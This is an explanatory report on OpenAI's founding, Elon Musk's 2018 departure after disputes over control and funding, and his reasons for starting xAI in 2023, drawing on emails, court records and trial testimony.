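# xAI's founding as a reaction to OpenAI, and what it can show about a world without OpenAI

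## What are OpenAI and xAI, and why is one used to judge the other?

OpenAI and xAI are American companies that develop artificial intelligence. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in November 2022 set off the present AI boom, and xAI makes a rival chatbot called Grok. Both are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They also share a founder, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Musk started OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, and nine engineers and researchers. He left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in March 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024.

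OpenAI is much larger than xAI. It has about 4,500 employees and revenue of about $50 billion in 2026. xAI had about 1,200 employees and $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, with an operating loss twice as large as its revenue. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it twice, but this report calls it xAI for simplicity.

OpenAI's founders said they were building AI because they thought it was dangerous but would be built anyway, and that it would be better if they built it. That argument is the reason for comparing OpenAI with xAI.

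### A counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman sent Musk an email that later became public through the lawsuit. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not." In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf and the researchers earning startup-like pay if it worked. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation." By late June Altman had a fuller plan, and Musk agreed to all of it. Safety would be "a first-class requirement," and a board of five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world.

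Google was the company to worry about because it already owned DeepMind, the London lab then widely seen as the leader in the field. Musk told a jury in April 2026 that Google had the money, the computers and the talent, and that "there was no counterbalance," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Altman agreed on this point, testifying that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

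Musk traces OpenAI's founding to an insult from Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who expected AI to bring utopia. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's sworn account of a 2015 meeting at which Page called him a "specieist," meaning someone who favors humans over digital forms of life. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* gives a longer version, in which Musk asks what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page replies that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk says he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and answered, "An open-source nonprofit."

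Emails from the time support part of this account. Musk expressed alarm about Google in private as well as in court. In February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress," and that April he told an aide that OpenAI existed so that AI would not be "controlled by any one company or person." But Altman sent the written proposal of May 2015, which gave Google as the reason and did not mention Page. Musk was also less committed to an open-source nonprofit than he later told the jury. In November 2015 he thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would "probably" be better. Two months later he replied "Yup" when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology got closer.

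OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, drew a harsher conclusion at trial, arguing that Musk ultimately cared about winning the race with Google. This is hard to settle from the founding emails, because someone afraid of Google winning would write much the same things as someone eager to beat Google.

### The stated purpose and its critics

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). In the announcement, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wrote that human-level AI might greatly benefit society but might also greatly damage it "if built or used incorrectly," and that the world would need a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest." Altman and Musk were co-chairs. The backers had committed $1 billion, a figure Musk had pressed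 for because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. By 2021 OpenAI had received about $133 million.

The wording of the announcement has changed slightly. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text on the day, and in that version the founders wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely." MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same phrase. The word "safely" is missing from the copy now on OpenAI's website and from the drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged three days before the launch. This is thin evidence about anyone's motives, but it relates to a real tension in the plan. The founders saw wide distribution as itself a protection. Brockman argued in a March 2016 note to Musk that many agents of roughly equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. But the founders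 also accepted that some technology might be too dangerous to share.

On these stated reasons, OpenAI counts as a safety-motivated lab, meaning one whose founders gave reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for creating it. The label describes only the reason they gave, not what they did afterwards. It also has to mean more than having a benevolent mission statement, because Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, including Google DeepMind, the lab that OpenAI's founders wanted to forestall.

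On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court for permission to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Most had worked on safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). They complained that OpenAI was giving up its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had drawn them there. Much of their complaint concerned the company's charter, in which OpenAI had promised to put safety research first and to avoid a reckless race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, declared that the charter had been "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic recruits.

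Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, which is a reason to treat his claims with some caution. But he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. She did not decide whether the assertions were true.

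The restructuring that the twelve opposed went ahead in a modified form. OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and in December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of it. After almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI left the nonprofit in control. The business became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025, which is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove all the company's directors. When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest.

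It is fair to question how much that control matters, because at the closing the foundation was overseeing a company board that included all but one of its own directors. The foundation is certainly rich. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report from this December on its assets.

### From 2015 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
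| May 2015 | Altman proposes an AI project to Musk |
| December 2015 | OpenAI launches as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs |
| 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board, after a dispute in 2017 over who would control it |
| 2019 | OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Musk founds xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada |
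| November 2023 | xAI releases Grok |
| 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI; by May, xAI has dropped its public-benefit status |
| March 2025 | xAI merges with X, Musk's social network |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's business becomes a public benefit corporation |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI |
| May 2026 | Musk loses his lawsuit, the jury finding that he sued too late |
| July 2026 | xAI becomes SpaceXAI |
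| October 2026 | SpaceXAI becomes SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI |
| December 2026 | OpenAI remains a public benefit corporation under its foundation's control, and xAI remains a part of SpaceX |

SpaceX's purchase of xAI valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) connects the latest name change to President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence."

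### The argument from rivals

Altman's email of May 2015 briefly states the defense that people still offer for safety-motivated labs, which is that others would have built the technology anyway and would have behaved worse. The defense needs both claims. It is weak if AI would have stalled for a decade without OpenAI, or if Google would have built it first but been careful with it.

Nobody can observe the past decade without OpenAI, so its defenders compare it with other labs. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, announced the restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) and called the new arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry." That April, in response to the twelve former employees, OpenAI had told Goldman that it was only adopting the structure that Anthropic and xAI had. This was wrong about xAI, which had given up its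 public-benefit status about a year before.

Those remarks concern corporate form, not what would have happened without OpenAI. Still, the trial invited a more pointed comparison of the two labs. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* noted that Musk was asking jurors to distrust OpenAI's profit motive while running a for-profit rival. Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked to the lawyers that a number of people probably did not want "the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands." Someone defending OpenAI could easily go on to argue that xAI's failings show what the world would have got without OpenAI, since one of OpenAI's own founders built xAI without OpenAI's structure or most of its people.

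An example shows what is wrong with taking that step too quickly. Suppose two partners open the first bakery in a town and promise wholesome bread. After a quarrel, one of them leaves and opens a shop across the street, selling cheap loaves full of additives. The partner who stayed tells her customers that without her, they would all be eating bread like his.

She is making a claim about a counterfactual, which here means what would have happened if her bakery had never opened. No one can observe that, so she offers the shop across the street as a comparator, a firm whose observed conduct stands in for the counterfactual. But her former partner learned the trade in her kitchen and hired two of her bakers. He may sell cheap loaves because she already has the customers who want good ones. If she had never opened, he might have baked good bread himself, or he might never have become a baker.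 This problem is called contamination, and it occurs when the firm being judged changes the comparator's conduct. It can make her look better or worse than she should, and her customers can't tell which by tasting his bread. A baker in a distant town who had never heard of either of them would be a better comparator.

The counterfactual for OpenAI is a world in which nobody founded it in 2015, and the proposed comparison is xAI. But xAI may exist only because OpenAI does, and OpenAI may also be partly responsible for how xAI behaves, for better or worse.

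## Why did Musk leave OpenAI in 2018?

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. The official reason was a conflict of interest with Tesla, which was expanding its own AI work. The emails and trial exhibits record a longer quarrel, which began in the summer of 2017 over how to pay for computers and soon became a fight over who would be in charge. OpenAI says Musk left because his co-founders would not give him control, while Musk says they were planning to turn a charity he had funded into a business of their own.

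### The need for billions

In June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk an update on OpenAI's research, and the first item was computing power. He attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. In the past, he wrote, a large cluster of machines could run many experiments side by side but could not speed up a single one, so a university lab could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to join hundreds of processors and run one experiment 100 times bigger than a single machine could handle, in about the same time. A lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. This affected OpenAI's own work on a program to play Dota 2, a competitive video game. Even the simplest one-on-one version took more than 1,000 processor cores per experiment.

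Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way to ensure computing power was "not a constraint." A month later Sutskever told Musk that he wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips that labs use to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Donors could perhaps have covered that, but Sutskever also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, and thought AGI could be built with "less than $10B in hardware." He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, already had about 100,000 GPUs.

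Some of Sutskever's other forecasts in that email were much too optimistic, such as his claim that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But he was right that costs would rise, and if anything he guessed too low. By January 2023, Microsoft alone had agreed to put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Talk of a for-profit company followed almost at once. On 13 July Brockman described a meeting with Musk to Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his go-between with OpenAI. Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now," and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course." Brockman answered that OpenAI should become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and eventually a government project.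 On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best one-on-one Dota players, and Musk wrote that night that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI."

These messages come from OpenAI (2024), which published them that December to answer Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI naturally chose the ones that helped its case. Still, they are Musk's own words, and it is hard to read them without concluding that he favored a for-profit in the summer of 2017.

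### Musk's terms

Zilis wrote to Musk on 28 August with the questions that Brockman and Sutskever still wanted to settle. They were willing to let Musk have nearly full control for the first two or three years if he put in enough hours. But they would not accept any one person having absolute control of AGI once it existed, and they wanted an ironclad agreement to prevent it. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start a company.

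The talks continued anyway. On 4 September, Zilis and Brockman texted about Musk's wish for 50 to 60 percent of the shares, on which he had sounded "fairly non-negotiable." Musk would appoint four of the first seven directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. He also told the others that he needed to be chief executive.

Musk has always said that this control would be temporary. On 13 September he emailed Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He wanted the board to grow to 12 members and probably to 16, which would reduce his four seats to a quarter of the total. He told the jury that he also expected his percentage stake to shrink as new investors came in, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

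A rule in the same email weakens this defense. All but one of the existing directors would have had to agree before anyone could join the board or be removed. With four directors of his own, Musk could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. He may not have intended to, and he wrote that he would not expect to fill all four seats immediately, but his partners would have had to rely on his goodwill.

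OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives a less flattering account of why Musk wanted the majority. According to OpenAI, he said that he needed and deserved it, that he had been burned before by not having full control, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. When the founders discussed succession, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. Axios reported that Altman repeated the claim about the children under oath. These are the recollections of people who were by then fighting Musk in court, and none of his published emails mentions raising money for Mars or passing control to his children.

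Musk went as far as having his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. on 15 September. According to notes of a call that month, Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something that was "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something." (The founders used "B-corp" loosely for a public benefit corporation, and a C-corp is an ordinary company.) Musk's lawyers later quoted only the philanthropic half of that remark in a court filing. Musk also said on the call that the nonprofit should "still exist in some form," which is roughly the arrangement OpenAI has now.

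### The break in September 2017

On 20 September, five days after the registration, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts," which he and Brockman had signed. They wrote that they had been about to commit to the deal the day before but had realized they were making a mistake. They said the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk had told them he did not want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered to him a great deal. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated being one.

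They reminded Musk that he feared an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and argued that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They doubted that he would give up control later. They also doubted that quitting would protect anyone, because once the company was close to AGI, it would matter far more than any person in it.

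In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment either, and that they didn't understand why the CEO title was so important to him. They also admitted that the prospect of getting rich in two or three years had affected their own decisions and kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

Musk replied within ten minutes: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they had made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. He later added that this was not an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which he was no longer offering. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman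 and Sutskever said through Zilis that they wanted to continue with it too.

At trial Musk described the email as a betrayal. He said his co-founders had gone back on what they had agreed and really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible. Brockman's private notes from that September give this some support. He wrote that it was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics." Brockman was therefore worried about both Musk's control and his own share, though the warning about dictatorship could still have been sincere, since Zilis had passed on the same demand three weeks earlier.

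### The withheld money

By then Musk had already stopped his regular donations. He had been giving $5 million a quarter, and his last such payment was in May 2017, according to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), a trial report from The Verge. Birchall wrote in an email that a payment had been "ready to go out" when he heard what Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever (Lopatto, 2026). OpenAI (2024) said in its first public reply to Musk, in March of that year, that he withheld the money during the negotiations and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs instead.

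Musk's explanation is that he was losing confidence in the team. The timing fits both that and an attempt to put pressure on them. If the next payment was due in August, he had missed it before the "final straw" email, while he was still negotiating for a majority stake. He did, however, keep paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

Musk has given different figures for how much he donated to OpenAI. In 2015 he offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide of the $1 billion OpenAI announced. According to The Tribune, he posted in March 2023 that he had donated $100 million, and soon afterwards told CNBC it was more like $50 million. The Tribune also reported that TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million. One likely reason TechCrunch found so little is that Musk gave through Y Combinator's charity and through donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of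 a donor's money and pass it on at the donor's suggestion. The money therefore did not reach OpenAI under his name.

The best figure for Musk's contributions to OpenAI is $38 million. Judge Gonzalez Rogers used it in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, and Musk gave the same figure on the witness stand, "in strict monetary terms." She counted his quarterly gifts plus $12.7 million in rent, which would come to $37.7 million with five gifts of $5 million. Musk provided a little over a quarter of the $133 million in donations that OpenAI (2025) reported for 2016 to 2020. His share was much larger at the start. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had not expected to be 70 percent of the cash contributions.

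Many accounts give $44 million instead, a figure that comes from Musk's lawyers. In his first complaint, in February 2024, Musk claimed he had given over $44 million between 2016 and 2020, as reported in *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'Flagrant Breaches' of Contract*. In his second suit that year, he put it at $44.6 million, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's statement that it had raised "less than $45M from Elon" is true on either figure. It is unclear what accounts for the other $6 million or so, though one guess is that the higher figure includes gifts other than cash, which the lawyers argued about separately.

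### From a coin offering to Tesla

Musk wanted guarantees before he would resume funding. OpenAI says that in early October 2017 he asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and agreeing not to poach staff. They considered this but never accepted. They feared being stuck in an organization that could not raise enough money while Musk was free to start a competitor.

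That was a reasonable fear. Musk had hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, to work at Tesla earlier in the year, after OpenAI staff had helped with Tesla's self-driving software. He had also told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had no problem with Neuralink pitching jobs to people at OpenAI. Asked about this in court, he said, "I believe it's a free world."

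In January 2018, the founders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, which they hoped would raise $10 billion. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed to it in mid-January. OpenAI's safety staff were worried about unintended effects, and by 31 January Musk had also turned against the offering, writing that it would cause a "massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI and everyone associated with it.

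In the same email Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google." He could think of two remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and perhaps both. The first would need far more donations and a stronger board. If they did not fix the problem, he would cut his involvement to near zero. Brockman replied that OpenAI should do more work on safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also said it should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because the "moral high ground" was its biggest tool.

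Karpathy sent Musk a different answer that night. He wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and could not match Google, an $800 billion company, with its current funding. Continuing to publish its research might even help Google, which could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Turning OpenAI into a business would mean building a product from scratch, which would distract the researchers and expose them to pressure from investors. The best option, he argued, was for OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow." OpenAI's researchers would speed up work on Tesla's self-driving software, which would increase car sales, and the revenue would pay for AI research on Google's scale.

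Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever early on 1 February and called it "exactly right." He thought the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small even with Tesla, but "it just isn't zero." According to OpenAI, he had been pressing for a merger with Tesla since the previous autumn.

His co-founders refused to merge OpenAI with Tesla. OpenAI says its staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Brockman and Sutskever had already objected in September to running even a chip purchase through a company obliged to maximize shareholder returns. A merger would also have brought back the problem they had just escaped, because Musk ran Tesla.

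### The farewell meeting

Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff on 20 February 2018. About 50 to 60 people attended, according to The American Bazaar (2026). He told them that Tesla would soon be competing with OpenAI for engineers and that this gave him a conflict of interest. OpenAI says he also encouraged the team to pursue the path it saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla because he believed only Tesla could raise that much.

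The official reason was therefore true but incomplete. Musk had had a conflict of interest for at least a year, but the official reason left out that he had tried to resolve it by putting OpenAI inside Tesla.

The meeting went badly when staff asked about safety. Joshua Achiam, who had joined as an intern the previous September and is now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk seemed to want to race toward AGI because he feared DeepMind would reach it first. Achiam told him this was unsafe and reckless. "He snapped and called me a jackass," Achiam said. At the next staff meeting, his colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety," according to Piedmont Exedra. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, presented it.

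Musk denied this in his testimony. Lopatto reported him as saying that he might have told someone "don't be a jackass" in a friendly way but had not called anyone a jackass. Brockman supported the more hostile version of the meeting. According to The Nightly, he testified that Musk had announced he would develop AI at Tesla without regard for safety, and had told employees that there was no point in the sheep insisting on safety if the wolves did not.

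Achiam and Brockman both work for OpenAI and were recalling a meeting from eight years earlier. The trophy makes the insult easier to believe, because it is an odd thing for colleagues to make up. Brockman's summary is more doubtful than the remark he recalled. A remark about sheep and wolves could mean that safety doesn't matter, but it could also mean that careful people achieve nothing if careless people win the race. The second meaning is close to the founders' argument for starting OpenAI.

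### The donor and the founder

The case that Musk was a wronged donor rests mostly on what his co-founders told him and what they wrote in private. He had asked them in writing to either leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and they had said they would keep it one. On 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote in his notes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp," and that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and then changed it three months later, "it was a lie." He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out." He predicted that Musk could "correctly" say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. He added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt."

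Fortune (2026) called Brockman's notes the most damaging piece of evidence for Musk's claim that OpenAI had deceived him. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) says he was "conned along with the public." Later events make the notes look worse. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether the big donors knew, and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back." OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and then moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into it. Meanwhile, Musk had paid almost $10 million more in rent.

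OpenAI answers that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's October demands, and that he refused because accepting them and then changing course would have been dishonest. The longer version of the notes supports this reading of the line about a lie. It also describes Sutskever as feeling that it would be morally wrong to kick Musk out. But it does not explain away Brockman's prediction about Musk's story. Brockman seems to have thought that Musk had a false impression of their plans, and he did not write that he meant to correct it.

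OpenAI's account, that Musk left because he couldn't be in charge, has the simpler chronology. Musk agreed to a for-profit, registered one and asked to own most of it. When the others refused, he proposed joining OpenAI to Tesla, a for-profit he already controlled, and when they refused that too, he left. He also seems to have been kept informed afterwards. Zilis told him in March 2018 that Altman was considering investments with a capped return, and Altman sent him draft terms that August, to which he did not reply. In December 2018 Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." He had told Brockman the year before that donors would never give that much. When OpenAI announced the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, Musk asked Altman only to make it explicit that Musk had no financial interest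 in it.

The explanation that Musk left only because he could not control OpenAI also leaves some facts hard to explain. He stayed on the board for five months after his partners refused him control, and in his email of 31 January he still offered a bigger, donor-funded OpenAI as one way forward. He also kept paying OpenAI's rent for two and a half years after he left. Judge Gonzalez Rogers noted that there was no evidence Altman had told Musk the specifics of the profit cap or the transfer of assets, so Musk knew about the for-profit but may not have known how much of OpenAI had gone into it.

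OpenAI's account better explains why Musk left when he did. The for-profit subsidiary did not exist in February 2018, and Musk did not see Brockman's notes until his lawyers obtained them years later, so neither can have driven him out. He did know at the time that OpenAI was short of money, and he believed it was certain to lose to Google. His co-founders had also turned down the two rescue plans he had pushed hardest, both of which would have put him in charge.

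## Why did Musk start xAI in 2023?

By February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Musk was recruiting researchers to build a rival. He says that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose and that someone had to build AI safely. OpenAI says he could not bear to see it succeed without him after he had written it off. Both sides became more insistent on their accounts after Musk sued in February 2024, when each had a case to win. What people said and wrote before then is therefore better evidence of his motives.

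### The complaint about Microsoft

For the first few years after he left, Musk objected to OpenAI's business only occasionally. OpenAI offered him equity in its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and he declined, according to the counterclaims it later filed against him (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and obtained exclusive rights to OpenAI's models in 2020, Fortune (2024) reported. Musk complained on Twitter about the license for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that June. He later testified that Altman quickly assured him that OpenAI was still a nonprofit pursuing its mission, according to techyes' *A Musk-Altman spat about Microsoft* (2026), a copy of The Verge's trial coverage. But he still tweeted "Nice work by OpenAI" when GitHub used the company's technology in Copilot, a tool that helps programmers write code.

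Musk's tone had changed by October 2022, when, according to Lopatto (2026), he and Altman exchanged a series of texts that were later shown at the trial. Musk told Altman he was "disturbed" to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion. He wrote that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and B round funding," meaning the company's earliest investments, and called the situation "a bait and switch." Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad." He reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity when it set up the for-profit, and said it would still be happy to give him some at any time. The quotes are from techyes' *What's going on here this is a bait and switch* (2026), another copy of The Verge's coverage.

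Musk told the jury that he had reacted to news of a $10 billion investment by Microsoft, which was far too large to be a donation. He also said that Altman's offer "felt like a bribe," according to Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI* (2026). That description is hard to judge without knowing the terms. The news site Emirates 24/7 described the offer as a chance to buy stock, but the message that the jury saw did not name a price. The offer would have amounted to a very large gift if Musk could buy at the 2019 price, but not if he had to pay the shares' full value.

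Musk's claim about the funding was exaggerated, since he had provided most of the cash only in OpenAI's early years.

Musk sent these texts before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, so he was already angry about the for-profit before OpenAI became famous. This counts against the idea that he invented the grievance afterwards to excuse starting a competitor. But OpenAI was already worth $20 billion, and part of his complaint was about who had paid for it. The texts could have come from a donor who felt deceived or an early backer who regretted having no shares.

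At trial, Musk described three phases in his view of his co-founders (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). He was enthusiastic at first, then lost confidence, and in late 2022 thought "wait a second, these guys are betraying their promise." This account deserves less weight than the texts because OpenAI was arguing that he had sued too late, and a later discovery of the alleged betrayal strengthened his answer.

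### "What we need is TruthGPT"

After ChatGPT came out, Musk's public criticism turned to what the chatbot would and would not say. On 16 December 2022 he replied to a tweet of Altman's, warning that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" was deadly. In early February 2023 he called it "concerning" that ChatGPT had refused to use a racial slur in a hypothetical scenario (Fortune, 2023). He also complained that month that OpenAI had abandoned its original purpose as an open-source nonprofit and a counterweight to Google. On 17 February he tweeted "What we need is TruthGPT" (gHacks, *Elon Musk's latest project*).

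Altman texted Musk the next day. He recalled an old television interview in which Musk said how hard it was when his own heroes attacked him. "You're my hero," Altman wrote, and this was how it felt when Musk attacked OpenAI. He admitted that OpenAI had made mistakes, but said it had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control," the outcome he and Musk had co-founded OpenAI to prevent. The texts appear in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026).

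By then, Musk was looking for people to build his own chatbot. On 27 February, The Information, a technology news site, reported that he had been talking to AI researchers about a new lab and had picked Igor Babuschkin, formerly of DeepMind, to lead it. Babuschkin told the site that the work was at an early stage and aimed "to improve the reasoning abilities and the factualness" of language models. He said Musk wanted a more reliable model, not one with fewer restrictions. This aim was more modest and less political than Musk's tweets suggested, but Babuschkin was also trying to attract other researchers and may have chosen his words to appeal to them.

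Musk announced the project in an interview with Tucker Carlson that Fox News aired on 17 April. He said he was going to start "something which I call 'TruthGPT'," an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe, and that this "might be the best path to safety," TechCentral reported. He accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie and Larry Page of not taking safety seriously.

Musk also told Carlson that he had put a lot of effort into creating OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, but then "I kind of took my eye off the ball," and it had become a closed, for-profit company close to Microsoft. He said this left two heavyweights, OpenAI with Microsoft and Google with DeepMind. Carlson said the world seemed to need a "third option," and Musk answered that he would try to create one, although he was "starting very late in the game." TheWrap shows that the phrase "third option"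 was Carlson's, though news reports emphasized it as Musk's promise.

This history left out his own attempts to take control of OpenAI and to merge it with Tesla.

### The Zilis message

Shivon Zilis, who had carried messages between Musk and his co-founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2020. She had twins with Musk in 2021, and they now have four children together. In early 2023 she texted a friend that she had to resign from the board because Musk's "effort has become well known." When the friend asked if she was okay, Zilis replied that "when the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and is going to recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done."

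Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*, quotes the message without an exact date. A Washington Post story reposted by SarkariForms dates it to February 2023, which fits Zilis's LinkedIn profile, where her time on the board ends in March. She may have been reacting to The Information's report of 27 February, which would explain why the effort had just become well known. But Altman had also heard about it directly. Zilis said in her deposition that he phoned to say he had heard Musk was starting "a competitive venture," and that she answered, "if that's true, this is the time to resign." She no longer remembered the call when she testified, according to another copy of The Verge's coverage (techyes, 2026).

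This exchange is easy to confuse with older texts, which the Post places around the time Musk left OpenAI, five years before xAI. In those, Zilis asked Musk whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI to keep information flowing or start to distance herself. He chose "close and friendly" and added that he planned to hire some of OpenAI's staff.

The February message is good evidence that Musk intended to compete with OpenAI before he incorporated a company. Zilis was close to him, was writing privately to a friend, and was upset about losing a role she liked. She did not say why he wanted to compete.

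Her texts also weaken part of OpenAI's case. In its counterclaims, OpenAI called xAI's incorporation "clandestine" and said that Musk made his intentions public only in July. The incorporation was quiet, but Altman knew about the project in February, a news site had named the man leading it, and Musk described it on national television in April.

### The pause letter

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Time's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023) reported this on 29 March. The incorporation did not become widely known until mid-April.

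| 2023 | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| February | Musk tweets about TruthGPT, and The Information reports that he is recruiting | Musk questions Altman about OpenAI's conversion; Zilis tells a friend she must leave the board |
| March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 on the 14th; Musk signs the pause letter | Musk incorporates xAI on the 9th and tells his biographer that he is starting an AI company |
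| April | The Financial Times reports on a startup called X.AI; Musk announces TruthGPT on Fox News | Musk gives his new team its goals |
| July | Musk announces xAI on the 12th | |

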